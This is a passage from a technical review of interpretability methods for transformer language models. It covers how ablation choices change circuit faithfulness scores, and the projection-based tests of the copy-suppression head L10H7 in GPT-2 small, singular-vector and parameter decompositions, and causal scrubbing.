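Zeroing the first channel deletes part of head 2 and leaves most of head 1 in place. The two interventions would have the same effect only if each head wrote to its own channels and no others, meaning that every off-diagonal entry of the matrix (or, with larger heads, every off-diagonal block) was zero.

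Huang tested both versions of the intervention on GPT-2 small. The model had to continue a repeated sequence of four common words, so after "w1 w2 w3 w4. w1 w2 w3" the right answer is "w4". For each of the 144 heads, Huang measured how far each version lowered the log-probability of the right word. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and the five most important heads under one version were all different from the five under the other. Two random sets of five heads out of 144 would also have no overlap about 84% of the time, so the faulty version was no better than chance at finding the top heads.

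The result was the same for DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, where the correlation was 0.001 and there was no overlap in the top five. Both models belong to the GPT-2 family, but the argument applies to any transformer whose output projection mixes heads. Huang found the error in one codebase, so its frequency in published work is unknown.

The mistake is easy to miss because the faulty hook runs without an error and changes the model's predictions, as a working ablation would. Huang's remedy is to attach the hook to the input of the output projection and to run automatic tests before the experiment. On a small GPT-2 configuration, the tests check that

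- the correct hook zeroes exactly the requested head's slice of the projection's input and changes nothing else there;
- removing the hook restores the original output exactly;
- the faulty hook changes the logits but leaves the projection's input untouched.

The last test shows that a change in the logits is no evidence that the cut is in the right place. Senthil Kumar ran a complementary check in eight models from four families, adding up the separate contributions of a layer's heads and comparing the sum with the layer's real output. The two matched to within 0.00006%.

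### Six choices in testing a circuit

Code can be free of such errors and still leave many decisions open. Miller and colleagues list six that define an ablation test of a circuit:

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Heads and MLPs; queries, keys and values; neurons; learned features | Heads |
| Component | Nodes, edges or whole paths | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resample or noise | Mean |
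| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit specifies | Specified |
| Direction | Destroy clean information or restore it | Destroy |
| Set | The circuit or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

The direction and the set together determine what should happen if the circuit is right. Here, a clean prompt produces the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt is a similar prompt that does not.

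| Prompt | Researchers overwrite | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The circuit, to destroy clean information | The behaviour disappears |
| Clean | Everything else, to destroy clean information | The behaviour survives |
| Corrupted | The circuit, with clean activations | The behaviour returns |
| Corrupted | Everything else, with clean activations | The behaviour stays absent |

Restoring the circuit on a corrupted prompt and ablating everything outside it on a clean prompt both test whether the circuit is sufficient. But when the circuit is restored, every later component receives the restored activations, so clean information can travel along connections that the circuit does not include. Replacing all the connections outside the circuit with corrupted values prevents this.

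### How the IOI score moves

Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and changed the test:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Cut edges instead of nodes | Much higher, with a median well over 100% at the specified positions |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower (statistically significant for nodes but not for edges) |
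| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Compute the mean from more prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts in the order "Mary, John … Mary" | Lower than for "John, Mary … Mary" |
| Average each prompt's percentage | Much higher |

The edge result casts the most doubt on the published score of 87%. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads, which left open every connection among the circuit's own heads, including many that were not part of their explanation. When Miller and colleagues cut those extra connections too, the score rose to roughly 150%, so on balance the connections must have been reducing the logit difference. The aim is to match the full model, which scores 100%, so 150% is a worse result than 87%.

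The dependence on the number of prompts looks more like an estimation problem. Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven prompts per sentence template. With so few, the mean probably still carries information about the particular names in those prompts, which pushes the model towards wrong answers. Averaging over more prompts would weaken this effect.

### The order of averaging

Let $M_i$ be the full model's logit difference on prompt $i$ and $F_i$ the circuit's. Wang and colleagues averaged each over all prompts and then divided. The alternative is to divide for each prompt and then average the results:

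$$\text{ratio of averages} = \frac{\sum_i F_i}{\sum_i M_i} \qquad\qquad \text{average of ratios} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{F_i}{M_i}$$

Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4, 4 and 0.1 on three prompts, and the circuit has 3, 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 7/8.1, or 86%. The individual ratios are 75%, 75% and 1,000%, which average to 383%. The second figure is more than four times the first because of the third prompt, on which the full model barely preferred either name.

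The two formulas differ only in how they weight the prompts. Writing $r_i$ for $F_i/M_i$, the ratio of averages equals

$$\frac{\sum_i M_i\, r_i}{\sum_i M_i}$$

so it weights each prompt's ratio by the strength of the model's own preference. This makes it the more stable summary, and researchers still use a version of it: *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines faithfulness as a ratio of averages, after subtracting the score of a fully ablated model from both. However, it can hide large errors that cancel out. If the full model scores 4 on each of two prompts and the circuit scores 0 and 8, both formulas give exactly 100%, although the circuit is badly wrong both times.

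### Spread across prompts

Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's faithfulness scores vary widely between prompts, even with the test held fixed. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers scored in the tens of thousands of percent. They conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and recommend that researchers report the worst case as well as the average.

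Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that most of the extreme scores are harmless. They measured error as the recovered share's distance from 1, on tasks that included IOI and subject–verb agreement. Scores varied widely even with a separate circuit found for each prompt, so using one circuit for many prompts did not cause the variation. For one agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, the error was 0.27 with a circuit of 31 edges and about 80 with a larger one.

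They traced this to the denominator, which is the full model's effect. The worst scores came from prompts where that effect was close to zero, so dividing by it turned a small gap between circuit and model into a very large relative gap. Before division, the gap tended to be smaller on those prompts than on others. The pattern held in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on all three tasks they studied.

This explanation is convincing for the outliers, but less so for the spread in the middle half of the IOI prompts. GPT-2 small almost always scores the right name higher, and by a wide margin on average, so denominators close to zero should be rare. Wu and colleagues also report that prompts with different sentence templates rely on different circuits, which is a source of variation separate from the metric. In GPT-2 small, the agreement templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost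 no edges. A circuit averaged over several templates may therefore describe none of them well.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, also found variation in the effects of single edges. They cut edges in GPT-2 small one at a time and measured the exact effect on each input. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean.

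### Two other circuits

Miller and colleagues repeated their tests on a circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions, which Heimersheim and Janiak had found in a four-layer attention-only model and tested by resampling whole heads. If Heimersheim and Janiak had cut edges instead, the circuit would have looked considerably worse with resample ablation and better with mean ablation. The score also fell when Miller and colleagues restricted the circuit to the token positions in its description, which suggests that its heads also matter at other positions.

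The second circuit came from Nanda and colleagues, who studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. When Miller and colleagues ablated the entire model, accuracy was about 33% with mean ablation, which is what guessing would give, and 0% with resample ablation. Each replacement prompt named an athlete from a different sport, so resampling gave the model positive evidence for a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation but did much better with the mean. (Nanda and colleagues had set out to locate where recall happens rather than to find a complete circuit, so this does not refute them.)

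The pairing of prompts contributed to this result. If Miller and colleagues had drawn the replacement athletes at random from all three sports, the fully ablated model should have been right about a third of the time under resampling too. A description of a resample ablation test is therefore incomplete unless it includes how the researchers chose the other prompts.

### Two correct circuits for one program

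In a trained model, nobody knows the true circuit independently of ablation. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer. Their program, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

The compiled model has two layers with one head each, but it uses only the first layer's MLP and the second layer's head. The direct connection from the input to that head carries both the identity and the position of each token, but the head uses only the position, so whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation.

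With resample ablation, a researcher might replace the connection's values with those from the input z, w, w, y, x. The token identities change, but the third token is still marked as third, so the head receives the positions it needs and the output stays the same. By this test the connection is not part of the circuit. Zero ablation deletes the position markers along with everything else, and the model fails. By that test the connection is essential. (Mean ablation could go either way. A separate mean for each position would preserve the markers, whereas a single mean over all positions would erase them.)

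This discrepancy had already affected a comparison of methods. Conmy and colleagues used X-Proportion to test three algorithms that search for circuits automatically. Their "ground truth" contained the edges needed under zero ablation, but the algorithms used or approximated resample ablation, and none recovered the full circuit. Miller and colleagues changed the ground truth to the edges needed under resample ablation and adapted two of the algorithms to score edges instead of nodes. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly, both on X-Proportion and on a second program, which reverses its input. For the third algorithm, ACDC, which already worked on edges, changing the ground truth was enough.

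### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude from this that a set of prompts determines a best circuit only together with an ablation and a metric. In their words, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." For X-Proportion, researchers must decide whether working out token positions is part of the task. For IOI, they must decide whether the circuit should include whatever signals that a name comes next. Zero ablation removes that signal, so the circuit has to supply it. Mean ablation over IOI prompts keeps it, so the circuit only has to choose between the names.

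Some readers objected that a clearly stated question always has one correct ablation. That is compatible with the conclusion, since "How does GPT-2 do IOI?" is not yet a clearly stated question. Another objection was that researchers do not really use mean and resample ablation to answer different questions. Let $f(x, y)$ be the output when the circuit processes prompt $x$ and everything outside it takes activations $y$ from another prompt. On this view, researchers want to know the typical behaviour $\mathbb{E}_y[f(x,y)]$. A single resample gives $f(x,y)$ for one draw, and mean ablation gives $f(x, \mathbb{E}[y])$. Both would then approximate this quantity with little compute.

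This second objection is partly right. If researchers averaged over many resamples from the distribution used to compute the mean, part of the disagreement would be approximation error. But mean ablation and averaged resampling would still not agree in general, because a transformer is nonlinear and its output at the average activation is not its average output. The objection also doesn't apply to zero ablation in X-Proportion, where the two tests examine different computations.

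The conclusion that "the ablation defines the task" holds most clearly for the replacement value and the prompts it comes from. It does not describe all six choices, or all the changes that moved the IOI score. Miller and colleagues themselves say that researchers should test a circuit specified as edges by cutting edges, and should respect token positions when the circuit specifies them. In these cases the explanation determines the method, and a mismatch is a mistake. The number of prompts behind a mean affects the precision of an estimate, and the order of averaging affects how a score summarises the results, but neither changes what the circuit has to compute.

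### Later evidence

Méloux and colleagues confirm that the choice of replacement value affects which circuit researchers find. They searched for circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with several versions of a standard method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of cutting each edge. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either. On the greater-than task, switching from mean to counterfactual values produced a circuit with an overlap of only 0.57 with the mean-value circuit, although both disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs. Computing a separate mean for each position reduced the overlap to 0.30 and doubled the error rate. On subject–verb agreement, switching to counterfactual values hardly changed the circuit, with an overlap of 0.96. That stability is not very reassuring, though, because those circuits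 disagreed with the model about three-quarters of the time.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that, in early experiments on models trained to have few connections, a good score was much easier to reach with activation patching, which uses values from another prompt, than with mean ablation. But the circuits from activation patching were less complete, and the researchers found them unsatisfying.

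Senthil Kumar's *Circuit Condensation* describes a way to fine-tune a model so that a behaviour runs through fewer connections, using counterfactual values for the connections it cuts. With mean ablation instead, a 64-edge circuit for the Python documentation task in Gemma-3-1B scored 0%, and so did a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-3B, but a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 92%. Circuits from models without the fine-tuning were about as fragile when they cut a comparable share of edges, and those that withstood a change of ablation generally kept most of the model.

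Other results suggest the opposite. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified circuits of heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, then ablated each circuit and measured the loss of accuracy on every task. The losses under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97, and both methods led to the same conclusions. For circuits of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.86, depending on how they identified the circuits.

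*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that learns from its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating a set of heads made the model return to ordinary addition on every test problem, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value specific to each problem.

The size of the cut may explain much of the conflict. Li and Subramani removed a circuit and left the rest of the model running, and the off-by-one experiment also removed only selected heads. Senthil Kumar's two failing circuits kept about 2% of the model's edges and replaced all the others, so nearly everything the circuit received depended on the replacement values. The Llama-3.2-1B circuit that survived kept about 6%. Three circuits are too few to establish a trend, but Senthil Kumar also suggests that sensitivity increases with the share of edges ablated. If so, zero and mean ablation may agree when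 researchers remove a few heads but disagree when they ablate everything outside a circuit.

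## Projection ablations that keep only the explained part

A head's output often does several things at once, and an explanation may cover only one of them. Testing such an explanation requires keeping the part of the output vector that the explanation accounts for and removing the rest, which researchers usually do by projection.

### Projection onto and away from a direction

Projection splits a vector $r$ into a part along a chosen direction $u$ and a part at right angles to it. The part along $u$ is

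$$\mathrm{proj}_u(r) = \frac{r\cdot u}{u\cdot u}\,u$$

and the remainder is $r - \mathrm{proj}_u(r)$. Suppose a head in a model with a two-dimensional residual stream writes (−3, 4), and the unembedding vector for "love" is (1, 0). Projecting onto the unembedding vector keeps (−3, 0). Projecting away from it keeps (0, 4).

The first projection leaves the head's direct effect on "love" unchanged, because the dot product is −3 before and after (if the normalisation factor stays the same). But it discards the longer part of the vector, which may matter for other tokens. If the unembedding vector for "war" is (0.6, 0.8), the original output raises the logit of "war" by 1.4, whereas the projected output lowers it by 1.8. A fair test therefore has to compare the whole output distribution.

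### Copy suppression in head L10H7

McDougall and colleagues built their preserving ablation around a projection of this kind. They studied L10H7 in GPT-2 small, which is head 7 in layer 10, counting both from zero. Earlier work had found that a few "negative" heads, including this one, systematically lower the logit of the right answer on narrow tasks such as IOI. McDougall and colleagues argue that L10H7 has one main role on ordinary text, which they call copy suppression. On the prompt "All's fair in love and", it works as follows:

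1. Earlier layers predict a token that is already in the context, here "love".
2. At "and", L10H7 attends back to "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

This also explains L10H7's odd behaviour on IOI. The Name Mover Heads predict "Mary", which is in the context, so L10H7 suppresses it, but not enough to change the model's answer.

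To see how common copy suppression is, McDougall and colleagues looked at the 5% of completions in a large sample of web text where the head had the greatest effect. These completions accounted for half of the head's contribution to lowering the model's loss. A completion counted as copy suppression if some token in the context was among the model's ten most likely predictions just before the head, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. Of the completions they sampled, 80% met all three criteria.

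They also found that most of the head's effect on the loss was direct, running from its output to the final logits, so they limited the ablation to the direct effect. Neither the explanation nor the test covers what L10H7 does by influencing later heads.

### Evidence from the weights

Before ablating anything, McDougall and colleagues checked whether the head's weights could implement the mechanism. For the OV circuit, they calculated what the head would add to every logit if it attended to a single token. They represented that token by the output of the first MLP, given only the token itself, because later layers of GPT-2 small seem to identify tokens from this output and not from the original embedding. (Deleting the original embedding just after the first MLP even lowers the model's loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.)

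For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten that the head would lower most. Many of the exceptions were function words, such as "of" and "the". On real text, when a source token received more than 10% of the head's attention, it was among the ten most suppressed tokens 78.2% of the time.

To test the QK circuit, they gave the head a query made of one token's unembedding vector, which stands for a confident prediction of that token, and compared it with the keys for all tokens. The matching key scored highest for 95.7% of the vocabulary. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the head might have been matching similar vectors. But the match was much weaker when they built the query from the first MLP's output instead, so the head seems to respond to a prediction of the token and not merely to its presence.

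These results are for idealised inputs. In a real forward pass, the query comes from a residual stream containing far more than one unembedding vector, and the head attends to many tokens at once. The weights show that L10H7 can do copy suppression, but not how much of the head's behaviour is copy suppression.

### The two steps of CSPA

Copy suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA) deletes everything the head does except copy suppression. It first splits the head's output into attention-weighted result vectors $r_S$, one for each source token $S$. It then restricts what the head can write and, in a separate step, which source tokens it can write about.

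The OV step projects each result vector onto the unembedding vector of its own source token and keeps the projection only if it is negative:

$$r_S \;\to\; \min(0,\; r_S\cdot \hat u_S)\,\hat u_S$$

Here $\hat u_S$ is the source token's unembedding vector, scaled to length 1. Suppose the source token is "love" and $\hat u_S$ is (1, 0). If the result vector is (−3, 4), the step leaves (−3, 0). If the result vector is (3, 4), the step leaves nothing, because raising the logit of "love" is copying, not copy suppression. Each source token has its own direction, so the head's total output can still point in many directions.

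The QK step selects tokens instead of directions. At each destination, the researchers apply the logit lens to the residual stream and rank the source tokens by their predicted probability. They keep the result vectors from the top 5% and replace the others with their mean. In a context of 400 tokens, this leaves about 20.

At "and" in the example, "love" has a high predicted probability, so it passes the QK filter. The OV step then keeps only the part of that token's result vector that suppresses "love".

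### Effect explained

To turn the damage from CSPA into a score, McDougall and colleagues compare it with the damage from mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect. They measure both as the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, averaged over web text:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline D_{\text{CSPA}}}{\overline D_{\text{MA}}}$$

A score of 100% means the head's preserved part reproduces the model's predictions exactly. A score of 0% means keeping this part is no better than removing the head, and a negative score means it is worse. Because the formula divides one average by another, completions where the head has a large effect dominate the score.

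In the earlier three-token example, the clean model gives probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and a full ablation changes them to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), for a KL divergence of 0.085. Suppose a preserving ablation gives (0.66, 0.22, 0.12). Its divergence is

$$0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.66} + 0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.22} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.12} \approx 0.004$$

so the effect explained is about 95%.

This score sounds more impressive than it is. The preserving ablation moves each probability by a fifth as much as the full ablation does, so by that measure it recovers 80% of the effect. The score is higher because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so a fifth of the change produces about 4% of the divergence. Effect explained behaves like the share of variance explained in a regression. If the changes are small, a score of 77% means typical errors are still about half as large as those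 from removing the head altogether.

McDougall and colleagues ran the two steps separately and together:

| Ablation | What remains of the head's direct effect | Effect explained |
|---|---|---|
| OV step only | Suppression of each source token's own logit | 81.1% |
| QK step only | Full result vectors from the top 5% of predicted source tokens | 95.2% |
| Both (CSPA) | Suppression of the top 5% of predicted source tokens | 76.9% |

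They also sorted the completions into 100 groups by how much damage mean ablation did. In the group with the most damage, CSPA explained 88.1% of the effect, so the explanation is at its best where the head matters most. (The score does need a baseline, since the same ablation recovers more than half of the divergence for many other heads.)

Most of the unexplained effect comes from the OV step. One likely reason is that a single unembedding direction is too narrow. In 42% of cases where the head attended strongly to a source token, that token was among the ten most suppressed, but some other token was suppressed more. In 90% of these cases, the other token was closely related to the source token, such as a plural, a capitalised form, a version with a leading space, or the whole word that the source token was part of. For instance, when the tokenizer split "Berkeley" into "Ber" and "keley",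 attention to "keley" mainly suppressed the single token " Berkeley".

Projection works badly when the head suppresses a related token more than the source token itself. In these cases, the average cosine similarity between the two tokens' unembedding vectors was 0.52. If the two vectors are equally long, the projected output lowers the related token's logit only about half as much as the source token's, although the real head lowered it more. McDougall and colleagues suggest that "semantic copy suppression" would describe the head's behavior more accurately.

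### Why the head attends where it does

The QK step scored 95.2%, but it is a much weaker test than the OV step. It filters source tokens by how strongly the model predicts them and leaves the attention weights at their original values. The result shows that the head nearly always has its effect through the most strongly predicted tokens, but not that it attends to them because they are predicted. If L10H7 attended to "love" for some unrelated reason, "love" would still pass the filter as long as it was among the top 5%.

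A true projection would recompute the attention using only the information that the explanation allows. In a separate experiment, McDougall and colleagues recalculated each source token's attention score from the part of the destination's residual stream along that token's unembedding vector. They left the OV circuit unchanged, so any damage came from the change in attention. This ablation explained only 25% of the head's effect.

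A two-dimensional example shows how the projection can lose much of the attention score. Suppose the destination's residual stream is (3, 4), the unembedding vector for "love" is (1, 0), and the QK matrix turns the source token into (2, 1). The score is the dot product of (3, 4) and (2, 1), which is 10. Keeping only the part of the residual stream along the unembedding vector, (3, 0), gives a score of 6. The other 4 comes from the perpendicular part, (0, 4), which the explanation doesn't cover.

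The worst failures often involved proper nouns. The original model attended most to a capitalised word nine times as often as the ablated version did. To fix this, the researchers projected onto the space spanned by the unembedding vectors of all related tokens, such as "pier" and "Pier", instead of onto a single vector. They also fitted a scaling factor and a constant for every token in the vocabulary, using data separate from the test set. These changes raised the share of the effect explained to 61%. However, the improved version has two fitted numbers for each of 50,257 tokens, so it is no longer a simple account of when the head attends.

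In 57 of 6,000 test cases, the improved ablation still had a KL divergence of at least 0.1. In 39 of those 57, the model attended most to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that the projection misses some cases of copy suppression, rather than that the head has another function. That is plausible, but we would also expect a high share of capitalised words if the head had a separate rule for names.

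Their IOI results show that the missing information is important. Two Name Mover Heads supply most of the query information that makes L10H7 attend to the right name instead of the wrong one. The researchers split this contribution into a part along the right name's unembedding vector and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was slightly more important, and they do not know what it represents.

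The evidence for copy suppression is therefore strong on what L10H7 writes and which tokens it writes about, but incomplete on why it attends to them. The ablation behind the 76.9% figure uses the model's actual attention weights. An ablation that applied both the OV projection and a true query projection would presumably score much lower.

### Directions from the weights

The unembedding directions in CSPA came from a hypothesis about what the head does. Researchers without a hypothesis can take candidate directions from the head's own weights, using singular value decomposition. This writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

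$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each piece takes its input's component along $v_k$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_k$, and writes the result along $u_k$. The $v_k$ are orthogonal to one another, and so are the $u_k$. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 internal dimensions, so its QK and OV matrices each have at most 64 such pieces.

In the QK circuit, each piece adds $\sigma_k\,(x_D\cdot u_k)(v_k\cdot x_S)$ to the attention score. For example, with singular values 3 and 1, directions along the two axes, $x_D = (2, 1)$ and $x_S = (1, 4)$, the pieces contribute 6 and 4. Deleting the first piece lowers the score from 10 to 4.

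*Talking Heads* (2024) provided some early evidence that these pieces matter. It set the outputs of certain heads to a multiple of one singular vector, bypassing their attention entirely, and this influenced which name the model chose. Using random heads or other singular vectors did not have the same effect. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) likewise found that signals in a few singular directions causally affected attention and GPT-2's performance on IOI.

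Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied why a model's features, the directions it uses to represent concepts, should line up with singular vectors. They used a small artificial model where they could see both, and trained a head to attend whenever one feature was present at the destination and another at the source. The trained head had a single large singular value, whose two singular vectors pointed along the two features. They also proved that the match is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions. Otherwise, the singular vectors are distorted versions of the features, although in the artificial model the alignment persisted even when the features were spread quite unevenly.

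In a real model nobody knows the features in advance, so Franco, Loughridge and Crovella tested a consequence of the theory. If features lie along singular vectors, only a few pieces should account for a head's attention to a particular token. They measured a source token's score relative to the average score of the other tokens. For the heads involved in IOI, one to four pieces were typically enough to reach this relative score in Pythia-160M, and the number was also small for most such heads in GPT-2 small. The pattern disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, so a few large singular values alone did not produce it.

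The pieces that contributed most often had some of the smallest singular values. Simplifying a head by keeping only the pieces with the largest singular values might therefore delete the ones that matter for the task. The small counts also don't rule out large contributions from the other pieces, because the researchers counted the smallest set whose sum reaches the full relative score, and the remaining contributions could cancel out. The researchers ran no ablations on real models.

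### Removing singular directions

A companion method, ACC++, does remove such directions. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) start from one head attending to one token on one prompt. They split the destination's residual stream into the outputs of all earlier components and project each output onto each singular direction of the head's QK matrix. For a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, this gives about 8,400 candidate signals. They rank the signals by their estimated contribution to the attention weight and remove them one at a time, largest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. They then do the same on the source side and repeat the process for the heads that produced the signals.

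On three tasks in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, most of the identified signals used a single singular direction. The traces were much smaller than those from an earlier version of the method. For IOI in Gemma-2-2B, the average number of connections fell from 7,086 to 215. Removing selected signals during IOI often changed the model's performance, although the residual stream before and after removal had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Because the residual stream changed so little, the effect is less likely to have come from pushing the model into an unnatural state, as a cruder ablation might.

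ACC++ runs the opposite test from CSPA. It finds signals whose removal destroys the attention, which doesn't establish that those signals alone could produce it. Its list of signals may also be incomplete. If three signals support the attention equally and removing two crosses the threshold, it leaves out the third. The directions can also vary by prompt. In GPT-2 small, the same heads received different signals depending on the order of the two names, so a projection chosen on one type of IOI prompt may be wrong for another.

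Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, used singular directions for a preserving ablation of GPT-2 small as a whole. They decomposed the QK and OV matrices of every head, along with the MLP matrices, and gave each piece a mask value between 0 and 1. In the OV and MLP matrices, a piece with mask value $m_k$ receives the input

$$m_k\,x + (1-m_k)\,x_{\text{corrupt}}$$

where $x_{\text{corrupt}}$ comes from a similar prompt with a different answer. In the QK matrices, the mask simply scales the piece down, which amounts to zero ablation when the mask is 0. Training then adjusts the masks to minimise the KL divergence from the original model plus a penalty on the total of the mask values.

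| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Exact match with the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91.3% | 0.21 | 77% |
| Greater-than | 95.2% | 0.23 | 33% |
| Gender pronouns | 96.8% | 0.13 | 86% |

The IOI result is impressive considering how much the masks removed. In Li and Janson's tests, zeroing one component on IOI gave an average divergence of 0.058, although the prompts were different. The greater-than result is weak, with an exact match of 33%. Ahmad and colleagues do not divide their divergences by the divergence of a fully ablated model, so none of them is an effect explained in McDougall and colleagues' sense. They report that the learned masks had a much lower divergence than masks that kept the largest singular values or random ones.

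Within one Name Mover Head, L9H6, Ahmad and colleagues found several directions with different apparent roles. One gave an average value of +3.52 to names and −4.44 to action words such as "went", and another responded almost exclusively to the first token of the text. They inferred these roles from the tokens that activate each direction, and they acknowledge that they have not established how each direction affects the model's output. They have stronger evidence for pronouns, where changing the strength of directions that favour "he" or "she" reversed the pronoun the model predicted every time. But a large enough change along any direction that favours one word over the other could have the same effect, so the result doesn't prove that the model normally predicts pronouns that way.

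Singular vectors can also be computed from a head's behaviour on particular prompts. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) inserts a concept into a model's activations and tests whether the model can report where. For each relevant head, the researchers took the change that the insertion caused in its value vectors, passed it through the output matrix, and decomposed the result. They then subtracted the five largest pieces, all the other pieces, or the whole change from the attention layer's output. Comparing the first two subtractions shows whether the five largest pieces matter more than the rest. The results supported a causal role for those five, but the size of the effect varied substantially between models.

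All these methods are limited by their use of singular vectors, which are at right angles to one another and number at most as many as the head's internal dimensions. If a head uses more features than that, or features that overlap, singular vectors cannot match them all. Ahmad and colleagues list the fixed directions as a limitation because their masks can only choose among them.

### Decomposing the weights by ablation

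Parameter decomposition avoids the restriction by learning the pieces. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each weight matrix into a sum of pieces that each read from one direction and write to one direction, as in a singular value decomposition. Unlike in a singular value decomposition, the pieces need not be at right angles, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. A leftover term makes the sum match the original matrix exactly.

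The method learns the pieces from how the model responds when they are ablated. At every token position, a separate network assigns each piece $c$ a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the piece by a mask $m_c$, which can take any value between $g_c$ and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays in full, whereas one with an importance of 0 can be kept, partly removed or fully removed. Training rewards decompositions in which few pieces are important and the KL divergence from the original model stays low under these masks. Some masks are random, and others come from a search for the masks that do the most damage.

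Bushnaq and colleagues require that the unimportant parts be removable in any combination, which is stricter than CSPA's test. CSPA removes everything outside the explanation at once, so an explanation can pass by luck. Suppose two parts of a head change a logit by +5 and −5. Deleting both leaves the logit unchanged, so both seem irrelevant, but deleting only one shifts it by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues would therefore count both as important.

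They trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and applied the method to it. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces across the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices, and on average 205 of them had an importance above zero at any one position. When they kept only those pieces, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. So the decomposition loses a good deal of what the model learned late in training.

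It also passes its own strict test only in part. The KL divergence was 0.83 when the search for damaging masks ran for 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable. This seems reasonable, since a long enough search over thousands of masks might combine the unimportant pieces into a computation that the model never performs. But it is then unclear how many steps a good decomposition should withstand.

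In the second attention layer (layer 1), one of the six heads mostly attends to the previous token, and earlier researchers would have called it the previous-token head. The decomposition instead yielded one query piece and one key piece that extend across several heads, are active on nearly every token, and interact most strongly at short distances. Of all the query pieces, only this one greatly reduced attention to recent tokens when ablated. Removing the interaction between the two pieces eliminated attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had shown a moderate or strong preference for them.

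Ablating the previous-token head alone would have removed only part of this behaviour, along with anything else the head does. No query or key piece in the layer belonged to only one head. The right unit for an explanation may therefore be smaller than a head and spread over several heads.

Even these pieces can be too coarse, as Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some of them took part in two unrelated computations, one for positive inputs along the direction and one for negative. CSPA deals with the same problem by keeping only the negative part of each projection, because copying and copy suppression can lie along the same direction with opposite signs.

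Copy suppression in GPT-2 small may also be spread across heads. McDougall and colleagues found that L11H10, a head in the next layer, also performs copy suppression and often takes over some of it when they ablate L10H7. CSPA measures how well the mechanism describes L10H7, but it can't measure how much of the model's copy suppression happens in that head.

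## Replacing attention patterns with programs and rules

CSPA kept L10H7's own attention weights, so it could not test whether copy suppression predicts where the head attends. A more demanding test replaces a head's attention pattern with the one the explanation predicts. If the explanation is right, the model should behave as before.

### Causal scrubbing

Chan and colleagues described a general test of this kind in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). The researcher first states which parts of the model matter for a behaviour and what feature of the input each part represents. This hypothesis implies that many activations are interchangeable, and the researcher swaps them:

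- If an activation supposedly represents some feature, the researcher replaces it with the activation from a random input that has the same value of that feature.
- If a component's input supposedly doesn't matter, the researcher takes it from any random input.

For example, if a component checks only whether the first number in the input is greater than 3, its activation on an input starting with 8 should work just as well on an input starting with 5. The researcher makes all the permitted swaps at once, working backwards from the output, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

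A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, applies the method to a two-layer attention-only model. Induction heads continue repeated text. The model's tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", so when "urs" appears a second time, an induction head attends to the earlier "ley" and predicts it again. In the usual account, a previous-token head in the first layer makes this possible by storing, at the position of "ley", the information that the preceding token was "urs". The induction head then attends to positions where the stored token matches the current one.

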